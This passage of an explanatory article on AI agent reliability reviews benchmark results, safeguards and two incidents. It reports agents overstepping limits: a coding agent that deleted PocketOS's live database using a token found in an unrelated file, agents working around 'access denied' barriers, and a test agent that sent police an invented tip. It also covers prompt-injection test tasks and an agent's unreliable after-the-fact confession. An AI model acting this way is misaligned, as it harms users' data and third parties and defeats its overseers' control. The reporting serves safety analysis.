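| Business tasks | Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 (20 runs) | Below 0.01 |
| Business tasks | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 10.9 (20 runs) | Below 0.01 |
| Questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 (4 runs) | 69 |
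| Questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 (4 runs) | 76 |

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 runs on 241 of the 507 tasks. A company could leave those tasks to the agent if it knew which ones they were. Qwen3.8-27B would be harder to use this way because its success on most tasks varied from run to run. It completed 89 percent of the tasks at least once in 20 runs but only 11 percent every time.

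Newer models don't always do better on such work. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58 percent of single runs and the older GPT-5.4 in 65 percent.

Claude Fable 5.2 repeats its successes on individual questions very reliably, but its pass^4 falls from 91.5 to 73.7 percent when *Humanity's First Exam* scores families of questions instead of single ones. Repeating one question can therefore overstate how well a model will handle similar ones.

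### Twelve measures of reliability

Success rates also don't measure how much harm a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues combine their formula for consistent outcomes, described earlier, with eleven other measures in four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, and use of time and money across runs |
| Robustness | Performance when tools fail, data formats change or instructions have different wording |
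| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using a corrected part of τ-bench and GAIA, a set of research tasks that require web browsing and work with files. Accuracy rose a great deal over this period, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The models became better at matching their confidence to their success rate, but their outcomes remained inconsistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

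The overall score is the average of the first three groups and leaves out safety. Their safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

where the most serious violations have a severity of 1. An agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1 percent scores 0.99. Averaging that figure with the others would make the agent look excellent, so Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a reason not to use the agent.

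On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Another language model judged the runs, so these counts may contain errors.

### When all the runs agree on a mistake

Mehta's results show that comparing runs can miss many errors. On 61 percent of the questions where Claude's majority answer was wrong, its ten runs followed at most two different action sequences. The share was 25 percent for Llama and, calculated from Mehta's figures, about 46 percent for GPT-5 and 32 percent for Gemini.

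Claude was the most accurate of the four models, and it also had the largest share of consistent mistakes. This makes sense if improving a model mainly removes occasional slips, since the remaining mistakes are more likely to recur. Variation between runs also predicted failure less well for Claude than for the other models. Agreement between runs may become more common and less informative as models improve.

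Some apparently consistent mistakes are caused by errors in the test, as with "Pasek & Paul". Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them, including wrong reference answers. If the reference answer is wrong, an agent that handles the task correctly will be marked as failing on every run. A tester should check the reference answer before attributing a repeated failure to the agent.

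Agreement between runs makes a correct answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. When three of Claude's runs agreed, the chance of a correct answer rose from 81.5 to 87.8 percent. At that rate, a shop that paid refunds whenever three runs agreed would still get about one in eight wrong.

Collecting this evidence is cheap when an agent only reads. Mehta puts the cost of three runs at 3 to 15 cents per question, and the runs can't affect one another because searching leaves the documents unchanged. But if a refund agent runs three times on the live payment system, the customer may receive 120 dollars instead of 40. The runs also aren't independent, since the second may find the first one's refund and behave differently.

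Researchers avoid both problems by running agents in simulated environments. Li and colleagues reset each task's databases before every run. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing faulty software systems and built a fresh copy of the system for each of its 3,000 runs. Model fees alone averaged $3.28 per run for GPT-6 Astra. A company can test an agent the same way before deploying it, but the results will apply to real customers only as far as the copy resembles the real system.

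On the live system, the harness can run the agent three times up to its first state-changing call and hold all three calls back. It can then issue one refund only if the order numbers and amounts match, ignoring differences in how the runs word the reason. It has to repeat the comparison at every later state-changing call, because those calls depend on what the earlier ones did. This would probably catch a run that proposes 400 dollars by chance when the others propose 40. But if the harness has put last year's refund policy into all three contexts, the runs will probably propose the same wrong amount.

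## What tests of state-changing actions found

Comparing three runs before every payment takes time and money, so it is worth doing only if an agent makes consequential calls fairly often and gets enough of them wrong. Anthropic has published figures on how often such calls occur. Evidence on how well agents handle them comes mostly from simulated tasks, many of which researchers deliberately made difficult.

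### One call in 125

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which customers' programs use Claude. Claude classified each call and labeled 0.8 percent of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible. One example was sending an email to a customer.

The sample covers one provider during a few months in late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they could check Claude's labels only against internal data. They also couldn't tell real work from tests or link separate calls into complete runs. They saw little of the customers' own systems, so they couldn't tell whether a customer could restore deleted data from a backup.

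The 0.8 percent figure also depends on what the agents were doing. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files many times before it does anything final. The refund agent looks up an order and then pays, so half of its calls move money. A shop that applied the 0.8 percent figure to this agent would underestimate that share by a factor of about 60.

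Even 0.8 percent adds up. If a company's agents make 10,000 calls a day, about 80 of them will be irreversible. Suppose that each of these has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, which is an assumption and not a measured rate. The chance of at least one error in *n* irreversible calls is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The chance rises from about 8 percent over one day's 80 calls to about 91 percent over the 2,400 calls in 30 days. The same compounding lowers pass^k as *k* grows.

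The formula treats errors as independent, but errors with a common cause occur together. If the harness puts last year's refund policy into the context for a whole day, every refund that day may be wrong. This clustering does not change the table's average of 2.4 errors in 30 days.

| How errors occur | Chance of any error in 30 days | Errors each time |
|---|---|---|
| In single calls | 91% | 1 |
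| In batches of ten calls | 21% | 10 |
| In a whole day's calls | 3% | 80 |

With errors of the last kind, the company would probably make no bad payments in the first month and might conclude that its agents were safe. When an error did occur, the company would have 80 bad payments to try to recover.

### Extra changes and extra lookups

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, asked whether mistakes in state-changing steps do more damage to a task than mistakes in read-only ones. They analysed about 2,600 runs of τ-bench, the customer-service test. For each run, they counted the state-changing actions, *M*, and the read-only actions, *N*, and compared both counts with those of a successful reference run:

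d(changing) = |M(run) − M(reference)|

d(reading) = |N(run) − N(reference)|

They then used logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to several measurements, to estimate how each kind of deviation affected the odds of success. The table gives the percentage by which one more deviation reduced the odds.

| Model | Tasks | State-changing deviation | Read-only deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
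| GPT-5 | Retail | 65 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 87 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Retail | 55 | 2 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 91 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Retail | 92 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 96 | 19 |

A reduction in odds is different from a reduction in probability. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting those odds by 65 percent leaves 1.4 to 1, or a 58 percent chance of success, and cutting them by 96 percent leaves a 14 percent chance. The largest read-only effect in the table would lower that agent's chance of success only to 76 percent. Three of the six read-only effects could easily be noise.

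Part of this contrast arises because τ-bench judges runs mainly by the final state of the database, which an unwanted cancellation nearly always changes but an extra lookup cannot. The counts are also a crude measure of error. A run that refunds 400 dollars instead of 40 has the right number of state-changing actions, so it shows no deviation. A run that never issues the refund deviates by one, as does a run that issues it twice, although the shop can fix a missing refund much more easily than a duplicate.

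### Asking the customer first

State-changing actions made up only 14 to 18 percent of the steps, so Cuadron and colleagues designed a safeguard, also called SABER, that targets them and needs no retraining. Before a state-changing call, a second model adds a short reminder of the relevant rules to the agent's reasoning. SABER also restates the proposed call in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. To keep these exchanges from filling the context, it summarises the history in blocks and retrieves only those relevant to the current request.

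Cuadron and colleagues give the example of a passenger who wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy forbids. Without the safeguard, the agent changes the flight and charges an extra $100. With only the reminder, it obeys the policy but cancels the booking without being asked. When the agent has to announce the cancellation first, the passenger tells it to leave the booking alone.

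The researchers tested the safeguard on τ-bench and on a version in which they had corrected faulty reference answers, such as one that exchanged an item for the identical item. The table gives success rates in percent on the corrected tasks.

| Model | Airline, without | Airline, with | Retail, without | Retail, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5 | 78.2 | 66.9 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 81.4 | 83.0 |
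| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1 | 80.3 | 82.3 | 81.0 |

The weakest model gained the most. GPT-5's three-point gain on airline tasks amounts to about five runs out of 150, and Claude did slightly worse on retail tasks with the safeguard. More checking wasn't always better. On retail tasks, Qwen3-Thinking reached about 81 percent with either the reminder or the confirmation alone, but 78 percent with both.

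The simulated customers probably made confirmation look more useful than it would be in a real shop, because they were played by another model with a definite goal and no reason to hurry. A person who has already confirmed five harmless changes may not read the sixth. The customer may also gain from the agent's mistake. If the refund agent asks her to confirm a 400-dollar refund for a 40-dollar order, she may well say yes, so the shop has to check for such errors itself.

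### Acting before checking

In the regression, read-only steps look almost harmless, but a missing lookup is often what makes a payment wrong. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested this link directly. For each action *a*, they listed a set R(a) of facts that the agent has to establish first:

Supported(a) if and only if every r in R(a) is established before a

For a refund, the required facts might be that the charge is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is correct. These facts must be about the charge being refunded. If the agent looks up charge C1 and then refunds C2, the refund is unsupported, even if both charges were for $49.99. A program checks the record of each run against these requirements, so no second model has to judge it.

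Lin and colleagues' benchmark has 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 of them, the model only has to say whether a proposed action should go ahead, be blocked or wait. In the others, it has to investigate and then take one action, several actions or none. They ran five models, each in two harnesses, three times per case. The table shows each model's results, in percent, in the harness most closely associated with it.

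| Model | Judged a proposed action correctly | Completed a one-action task correctly | Acted before the evidence was complete | Succeeded when acting on complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7 | 60.3 | 38.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.5 | 52.7 | 45.8 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96.5 | 61.1 | 38.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.9 | 58.8 | 37.3 | 97.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 97.7 | 32.1 | 66.9 | 97.7 |

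When given the facts, the models could nearly always tell whether an action was justified. When they had to gather the facts themselves, they often acted before they had finished checking, though they nearly always carried out the action properly if they did finish. Lin and colleagues gave three of the setups the same cases in both forms, and the models judged at least 95 percent correctly but completed at most 52 percent, so differences between the cases don't explain the gap.

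In a further experiment, one decisive record was unavailable in 43 cases. The three models tested still acted about half the time. A system message warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect. Oddly, the models acted much less often when the requester assured them that someone had already checked the record. DeepSeek acted in 6 cases, down from 23. The unsupported assurance may have drawn attention to the missing record.

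These figures overstate how often an agent does damage, because an unsupported action can still be correct. An agent that never checks for earlier refunds is right whenever there isn't one. But if 2 percent of customers who ask for a refund have already received one, that agent will pay 20 of every thousand twice, which is 20 times the error rate assumed in the exposure calculation. Rerunning the agent would likely repeat the error, so the harness check described earlier, which allows a payment only after a recent lookup shows no refund, would help more.

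### Shortcuts in a project folder

Researchers have tested agents for dangerous actions since 2023, at first without real tools. In ToolEmu, published in 2024, a language model imitated the tools and made up their results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the safest agent in ToolEmu still failed 23.9 percent of the time, and that reviewers considered about two thirds of the failures they examined realistic. The same paper compares twelve models on four later or related safety tests and finds no sign that the tests ranked the models alike. The four tests covered different risks, such as harmful requests and hidden instructions, so a model's good score on one is weak evidence of its safety on another.

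Newer tests let agents run real commands in an isolated copy of a project. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way on a benchmark of 716 coding tasks. The benchmark, also called SABER, is unrelated to the safeguard of the same name described above. It marks a run as harmful if the agent carries out or recommends an unsafe action, or if the project ends up in a harmful state.

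The tasks contain three kinds of danger. In 289 of them, a file or a tool's output contains malicious instructions. In 186, there is no attacker, but the agent can choose a risky shortcut, such as resetting a database when a small correction would be enough. In the remaining 241, the request sounds reasonable, but a comment or configuration file indicates that carrying it out would be unsafe.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of harmful runs, at 54.7 percent, compared with 63.9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 84.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages leave out runs in which the model failed without doing harm or refused when a safe route existed. The average across the models was 70.1 percent with malicious instructions and 68.3 percent without an attacker. It was highest, at 82.5 percent, when the project contained a warning.

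Every task contains a trap, so the results don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. The scoring is also strict, because fixed rules flag dangerous commands and a second model can add violations but can't remove those flags. Comparing the situations is more informative than looking at the totals. Protection against malicious instructions wouldn't help in tasks with no attacker, and a warning in a project file is a weak safeguard.

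More capable models weren't always safer. DeepSeek-V3 failed harmlessly or refused unnecessarily in 26 percent of its runs, compared with 14 percent for the newer V3.2, but the share of harmful runs rose from about 54 to 69 percent. A less capable agent can avoid causing harm because it fails to complete a destructive action, such as resetting a database.

The harness made little difference to the average rate of harmful runs. On a sample of 100 tasks, 70.5 percent of runs in a plain ReAct loop were harmful, compared with about 68 percent in each of two other harnesses.

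### OpenAI's data-destruction tests

Developers also run such tests before releasing a model. In its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which describes the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI notes that a request as simple as "clean the folder" can hide a command that causes data loss. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent gets a coding task and must not overwrite planted changes and data that belong to the user. The first five scores below come from that card's table, as reproduced by OwnYourAI, and the last two from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

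| Model | Avoided destroying data (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 |

OpenAI may have changed the test between the two cards, so small differences between their results mean little. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful but left these out for GPT-5.6 so that it would work more independently, which may explain the drop at the end. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored 81 and 73 percent.

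An agent that gets little done can avoid damage more easily, so a score for avoiding damage should be read alongside how often the agent finishes its task. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each finished the task correctly without overwriting data in only 44 percent of cases.

The Decoder reported that, after its release, GPT-5.6 deleted files belonging to a handful of users. The model had tried to point HOME, the variable that holds the location of a user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, but then deleted the personal folder by mistake. The users had given it full access to their machines and turned off the sandbox. OpenAI called such cases extremely rare, but they are an example of errors with a common cause, since everyone who uses a model is exposed to the same faulty behavior.

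The newest results are much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different test, in which agents work with email, web browsers and sales software. Some tasks have ambiguous instructions or confusingly similar files, but every task has a safe solution. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome. The policy is a set of instructions, included by default, that tells the model when to ask the user for approval.

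| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Any unintended outcome of this kind | 18.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

For transactions, adding the policy to the old model helped almost as much as switching to the new model. Astra was also less likely to look for a way around a barrier such as an "access denied" message, doing so in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for Sol. OpenAI wrote the barrier test after it finished training Astra, so the improvement can't come from practice on the test itself.

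The zeros are encouraging but don't establish a rate of zero, as OpenAI acknowledges. If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests that resemble the agent's real work, without a single failure.

### Better models, more calls

The expected number of harmful errors is the number of calls, times the share that are irreversible, times the error rate for those calls. Better models reduce only the error rate. With the default policy, unauthorised transactions fell from 7.4 to 4.3 percent between Sol and Astra. If that ratio carried over to ordinary use, a 72 percent increase in transactions would bring the total number of unauthorised ones back to its earlier level, even though each customer would be safer.

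Use is growing at least that fast in programming. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, though they later shortened somewhat. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. Experienced users also let more actions run without approving each one.

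The share of irreversible calls may also rise if agents do more trading, booking and paying, which still make up only a few percent of the calls in Anthropic's sample. Programmers can often test an agent's work and discard it before anyone depends on it, but there are fewer chances to do this with trades, bookings and payments.

Caution learned with one set of tools may also fail to carry over to another. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small models to ask before deleting anything or sending a message. The models learned to ask with the office tools used in training, but did so much less often with the unfamiliar tools of an online shop. They seemed to have linked asking to particular tool names. Larger models probably generalise better, and Astra's results on tests written after its training support this. A shop with its own `issue_refund`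 tool would still have to test whether the model treats it as a payment.

Lowering the error rate tends to delay the first error. If the company with 80 irreversible calls a day cut its error rate tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, its chance of at least one error in 30 days would fall from 91 to 21 percent, but its chance over a year would still be about 95 percent.

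## Two incidents: a deleted production database and a false police tip

Even with a low error rate, an agent's mistake will eventually harm some company. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent used a single request to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. PocketOS got its data back. In July, an agent in one of Anthropic's tests sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, and nobody could unsend the tip.

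The main account of the deletion is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which Jer Crane, the company's founder, posted the next day. The hosting company, Railway, gave its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, its head of solutions.

### From a login problem to a deleted disk

The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes before they reach production, the live system that customers use. Railway stores its customers' data on volumes, which are virtual disks. A program can delete a volume over the internet if it presents an access token, a long string that works like a password. (Access tokens have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model produces.)

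| What happened | Who reports it |
|---|---|
| The agent found that login details in staging didn't match | Crane |
| It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked for | Crane |
| It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file | Crane; Abdelwahab confirms that the token was on the user's machine |
| It assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | The agent, when Crane asked it afterwards |
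| It sent a `volumeDelete` request with the token | Crane and Abdelwahab, who print the same command |
| The live data and the backups disappeared | Crane; according to Abdelwahab, the backups only looked unavailable |

Neither account includes the agent's log, so the number of rounds and any reasoning the agent wrote before the request are unknown. Crane says the deletion itself took nine seconds.

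The assumption about staging is the least certain part of the sequence, because it rests on the agent's explanation alone, and that explanation is ambiguous. The agent wrote that it hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume's identifier. It may have mistaken production's volume for one that belonged to staging, or both environments may have used the same volume. Abdelwahab calls it a production volume. In either case, one more round with a read-only query for the services using that volume would probably have exposed the mistake.

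The command would also have been hard to recognise as dangerous. It used curl, a common program for sending web requests, and `volumeDelete` appeared only in the text of the request. A filter that looked for file-deleting programs would have let it through.

### Two days without the data

Crane found a line in Railway's documentation stating that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The most recent copy that PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some of PocketOS's newest customers were still paying for accounts that were missing from the restored database.

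More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover the data. It eventually recovered the data, after two days according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got everything back. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, even those who haven't set up their own backups.

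PocketOS had no access to those backups, so only Railway could reverse the deletion. A customer could hardly have known in advance that this was possible. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletion through the API (the interface for programs) was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Only deletions through the website's dashboard had a 48-hour recovery window.

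The request that removed PocketOS's database had therefore worked as documented. Railway has since changed the API so that every deletion takes 48 hours to become final, and Railway also delays the deletion of backups. Tom's Hardware took Railway's announcement as an admission of some responsibility. A later section covers delayed deletion and other forms of undo.

### What each party could have prevented

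Crane blames Cursor and, even more, Railway. Computing reports that many readers of the post blamed Crane's company for giving an agent so much access. Any one of several parties could have prevented or reduced the loss.

| Party | What it could have done | Does this rely on the model's judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trained the model to ask before deleting anything outside its task | Yes |
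| Cursor | Held the request until a person approved it | No, if its filter recognised the request |
| PocketOS | Kept the token where the agent couldn't read it, and a recent backup with another company | No |
| Railway | Delayed the deletion, or issued tokens that couldn't delete volumes | No |

PocketOS had given the agent written rules against guessing and running destructive commands. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and the incident supports this. But harness controls can be faulty too. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves its plan.

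Crane and Railway disagree about the token. PocketOS had created it to manage web addresses, and Crane writes that nothing warned the company that it could also delete volumes. In Crane's view, every Railway token could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or environment, but admits that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A customer called sungkhum raised the incident on Railway's forum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, and another customer replied that limited tokens would be nice to have, apparently unaware that they already existed.

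A narrower token might not have been enough. The limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, not which operations it permits. A token limited to staging would have protected production. But PocketOS presumably also needed a token to manage the web addresses of its live system, and that token might still have been able to delete the live volume.

Crane also wants services to require confirmation before a destructive operation, in a form that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Asking for the word "DELETE" would achieve little, because an agent can type it too.

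Railway's 48-hour delay is less demanding because it only requires someone to notice the loss in time, not to recognise the danger beforehand. Crane contacted Railway's managers within ten minutes of the deletion, so the delay would probably have reduced a two-day disruption to a short outage. It would have worked equally well if an employee had deleted the volume by mistake.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

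Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied, "I violated every principle I was given", and said it had guessed, acted without being asked, not understood what it was doing, and not read the documentation. Crane presents this as a confession, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing".

The agent's explanation is better understood as more output from the process that produced the command. By then, the context presumably contained the rules, the command, its result and Crane's question. The model continued that text with a likely answer, just as it had earlier continued a different text with the command. It had no separate record of how it had reached the decision. Given the same context, another copy of the model could write an equally apologetic explanation for a deletion it had no part in.

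Other evidence can still confirm parts of the agent's explanation. The command shows that the agent deleted a volume, and Crane confirms that the rules the agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and the project's own. But the longer rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the deletion wasn't a git command. The agent also described deleting a database volume as the most irreversible action possible, but Railway reversed the deletion.

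The agent's claim that it had guessed about staging is plausible, but nothing published so far confirms it. A model explaining such a deletion would probably cite an innocent mistake like this even if the assumption had played no part. Reasoning the agent wrote before the request would be better evidence, because the request came after it in the same text. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, since an agent's actions don't always follow from its written reasoning.

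SecurityWeek describes a case with both recorded reasoning and later answers from the model. A Claude model attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise. In its recorded reasoning, it treated the systems as part of the exercise 87 percent of the time and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else only 1 percent of the time. When asked afterwards, it consistently answered that it had believed its actions were authorised. Those answers are credible because they match the record. Getting the same answer repeatedly adds little, because the model answers from much the same context each time.

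### Why one deletion can't show that chance was to blame

If the agent sampled its output, another run might have ended with a question to Crane, or with the same deletion. If a thousand users' agents meet the same situation, the chance that at least one user loses data is 63 percent when each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting the volume, and practically 100 percent when each has an even chance. A single deletion in the news is therefore unsurprising whether it was a rare slip or the result of a serious and consistent fault.

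Test results for the same model don't settle the question either. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that Opus 4.6 acted destructively in 40 to 48 percent of runs in one set of coding tests. Part of the model's output was already written when it took over in these tests, so the figures don't apply to ordinary use. The overall rate also doesn't show whether the destructive runs were concentrated in particular tasks, which would suggest consistent error.

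A replay experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Cursor or PocketOS would restore the full context from just before the deletion, including the rules and tool descriptions. They would replace Railway's API with an imitation that returns realistic responses but deletes nothing. Then they would let the agent continue from that point a few hundred times, with the same model version and settings, and count how often it tried to delete the database.

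The probability of the incident depends on the step from which it is measured. Suppose the agent has a 5 percent chance of deciding to delete a volume when it sees the mismatch, an 80 percent chance of then finding a token, and a 90 percent chance of then sending the request without checking. With these invented numbers, the chance that the agent sends an unchecked deletion request is 3.6 percent when it sees the mismatch and 90 percent once it has decided to delete the volume and found a token.

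| Replay starts | Runs that end in deletion |
|---|---|
| When the agent sees the mismatch | 3.6% |
| After it has decided to delete a volume | 72% |
| After it has found the token | 90% |

In this example, chance matters mostly in the first decision. A harness that ran the agent three times from the mismatch and followed the majority would lower the risk of deletion from 3.6 percent to about 0.4 percent. If it started comparing runs only after the agent had found the token, the majority would choose deletion 97 percent of the time, which is worse than a single run.

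The experimenters could also change one detail of the context and see whether the number of deletions changes. For example, they could test the agent's explanation by adding a line stating that the volume holds production data. If the agent then stopped deleting the volume, a mistaken belief about staging would be a good explanation, but if it carried on, something else must have contributed.

Anthropic tried this kind of change after the cybersecurity incidents, editing a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation and then letting Claude Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so a mistaken belief that nothing was real can't have been the only cause. A replay of the PocketOS deletion would also need to make the situation seem real, since the agent might behave differently if it recognised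 the imitation.

Reports also describe a deletion in July 2026, in which an agent mistook a production environment for a test environment, and the loss of a television season in October. Both are best treated as unconfirmed. Even if they were confirmed, each is a single event, so it would be just as unclear how much chance contributed.

### An invented witness

The Philadelphia tip came from a test whose instructions did less to rule out the mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists it among the sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted. The agent, running Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about open cases.

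The agent filled in the form as if it were a witness and reported "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the site gave no description of a perpetrator. The tip asked the police to get in touch, but the agent had left the name and contact fields empty.

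Anthropic had forbidden the agent to buy anything, sign in to a site, register on one or type in personal details. It had also ruled out submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms in general. A model could take "destructive" to mean only deletion and damage, so submitting a few sentences in a text box might seem harmless. The PocketOS agent went well beyond its task, whereas this one did roughly what its task required, but on a page where it should not have.

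Anthropic concluded that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", as quoted in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That may well be right, and it suggests that the agent wasn't trying to mislead anyone. But the police received only the text, and nothing in it marked it as an example.

According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This describes the PocketOS deletion well, since that agent met an obstacle and went looking for a token, but it doesn't explain the false tip, where Claude faced no restriction. Training a model to stop at obstacles might therefore do little to prevent another false tip.

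Incomplete instructions can't explain every case in the report. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times, Claude submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. Novaknown, citing other press reports, adds that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them.

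So many submissions are hard to attribute to a single chance error, but they don't give an error rate without the number of runs. Nineteen submissions in 20 runs would indicate a consistent error, while 19 in several thousand would be rare slips. Park Jeong-hwan's Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains that Anthropic repeats each task hundreds or thousands of times because the model does it slightly differently on each run.

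Repeated runs help testers find rare behaviour, but on the live internet they also produce more of it. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of submitting a real form on each run, a thousand runs will submit one on average. Testers can avoid real submissions by running the agent on copies of websites. Park notes that this is difficult when the task is to find obscure information on the web, and that most of the cases came from such tests.

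### Eighty-one days in the records

PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes, but the false tip disrupted nothing, so neither Anthropic nor the police had any reason to look for it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the agent sent it, while reviewing old test records. It shut down the test that day but didn't tell the police until 7 October. Novaknown quotes Anthropic as saying that it informed them as soon as its technical review was complete.

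The police then found the tip in their records. The website had marked the notification email as spam, and nobody had forwarded the tip for investigation. The police called the delay unacceptable and credited their own review safeguards with limiting the harm. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases in its report as minimal. The tip did little harm because of a spam filter in Philadelphia that Anthropic did not control.

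If the email had reached a detective in July, the police might have spent time looking for a witness who didn't exist, or raised the hopes of the victim's family. Anthropic's notice in October let the police mark the tip as false, which is a form of compensation, but it could not have undone the detective's wasted time or the family's disappointment. A 48-hour delay would have rescued PocketOS, but it wouldn't have helped here, because the police would still have received the tip on 20 July, more than two months before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

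A check therefore has to happen before the agent sends anything. Anthropic's harness could have blocked all form submissions, or held each one until a person had read it. The company has now turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. A business whose agent answers customers can't cut off that access, because the agent needs it to send messages.

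## A payment retried: how regenerated requests defeat protection against duplicates

The PocketOS agent and the agent that wrote to the police both sent requests they should not have sent. An agent can also do harm by sending a correct request twice.

Suppose a company's agent has to pay a supplier, Bob, $500. The agent calls the payment tool and the bank moves the money, but the network loses the bank's reply. After 30 seconds the harness stops waiting and returns an observation that the call timed out.

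### What a timeout leaves open

Three situations fit this observation. The request may have failed before the bank acted on it. The bank may have paid Bob without its reply reaching the agent, as happened here. Or the request may still be waiting in a queue, and the bank will pay Bob in a minute or two. The agent receives the same text in all three cases, so it can't determine from that text which one it is in, however well it reasons.

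The table gives the total Bob receives, depending on what the agent does next.

| Agent's next step | First request failed | Bank paid, reply lost | Request still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
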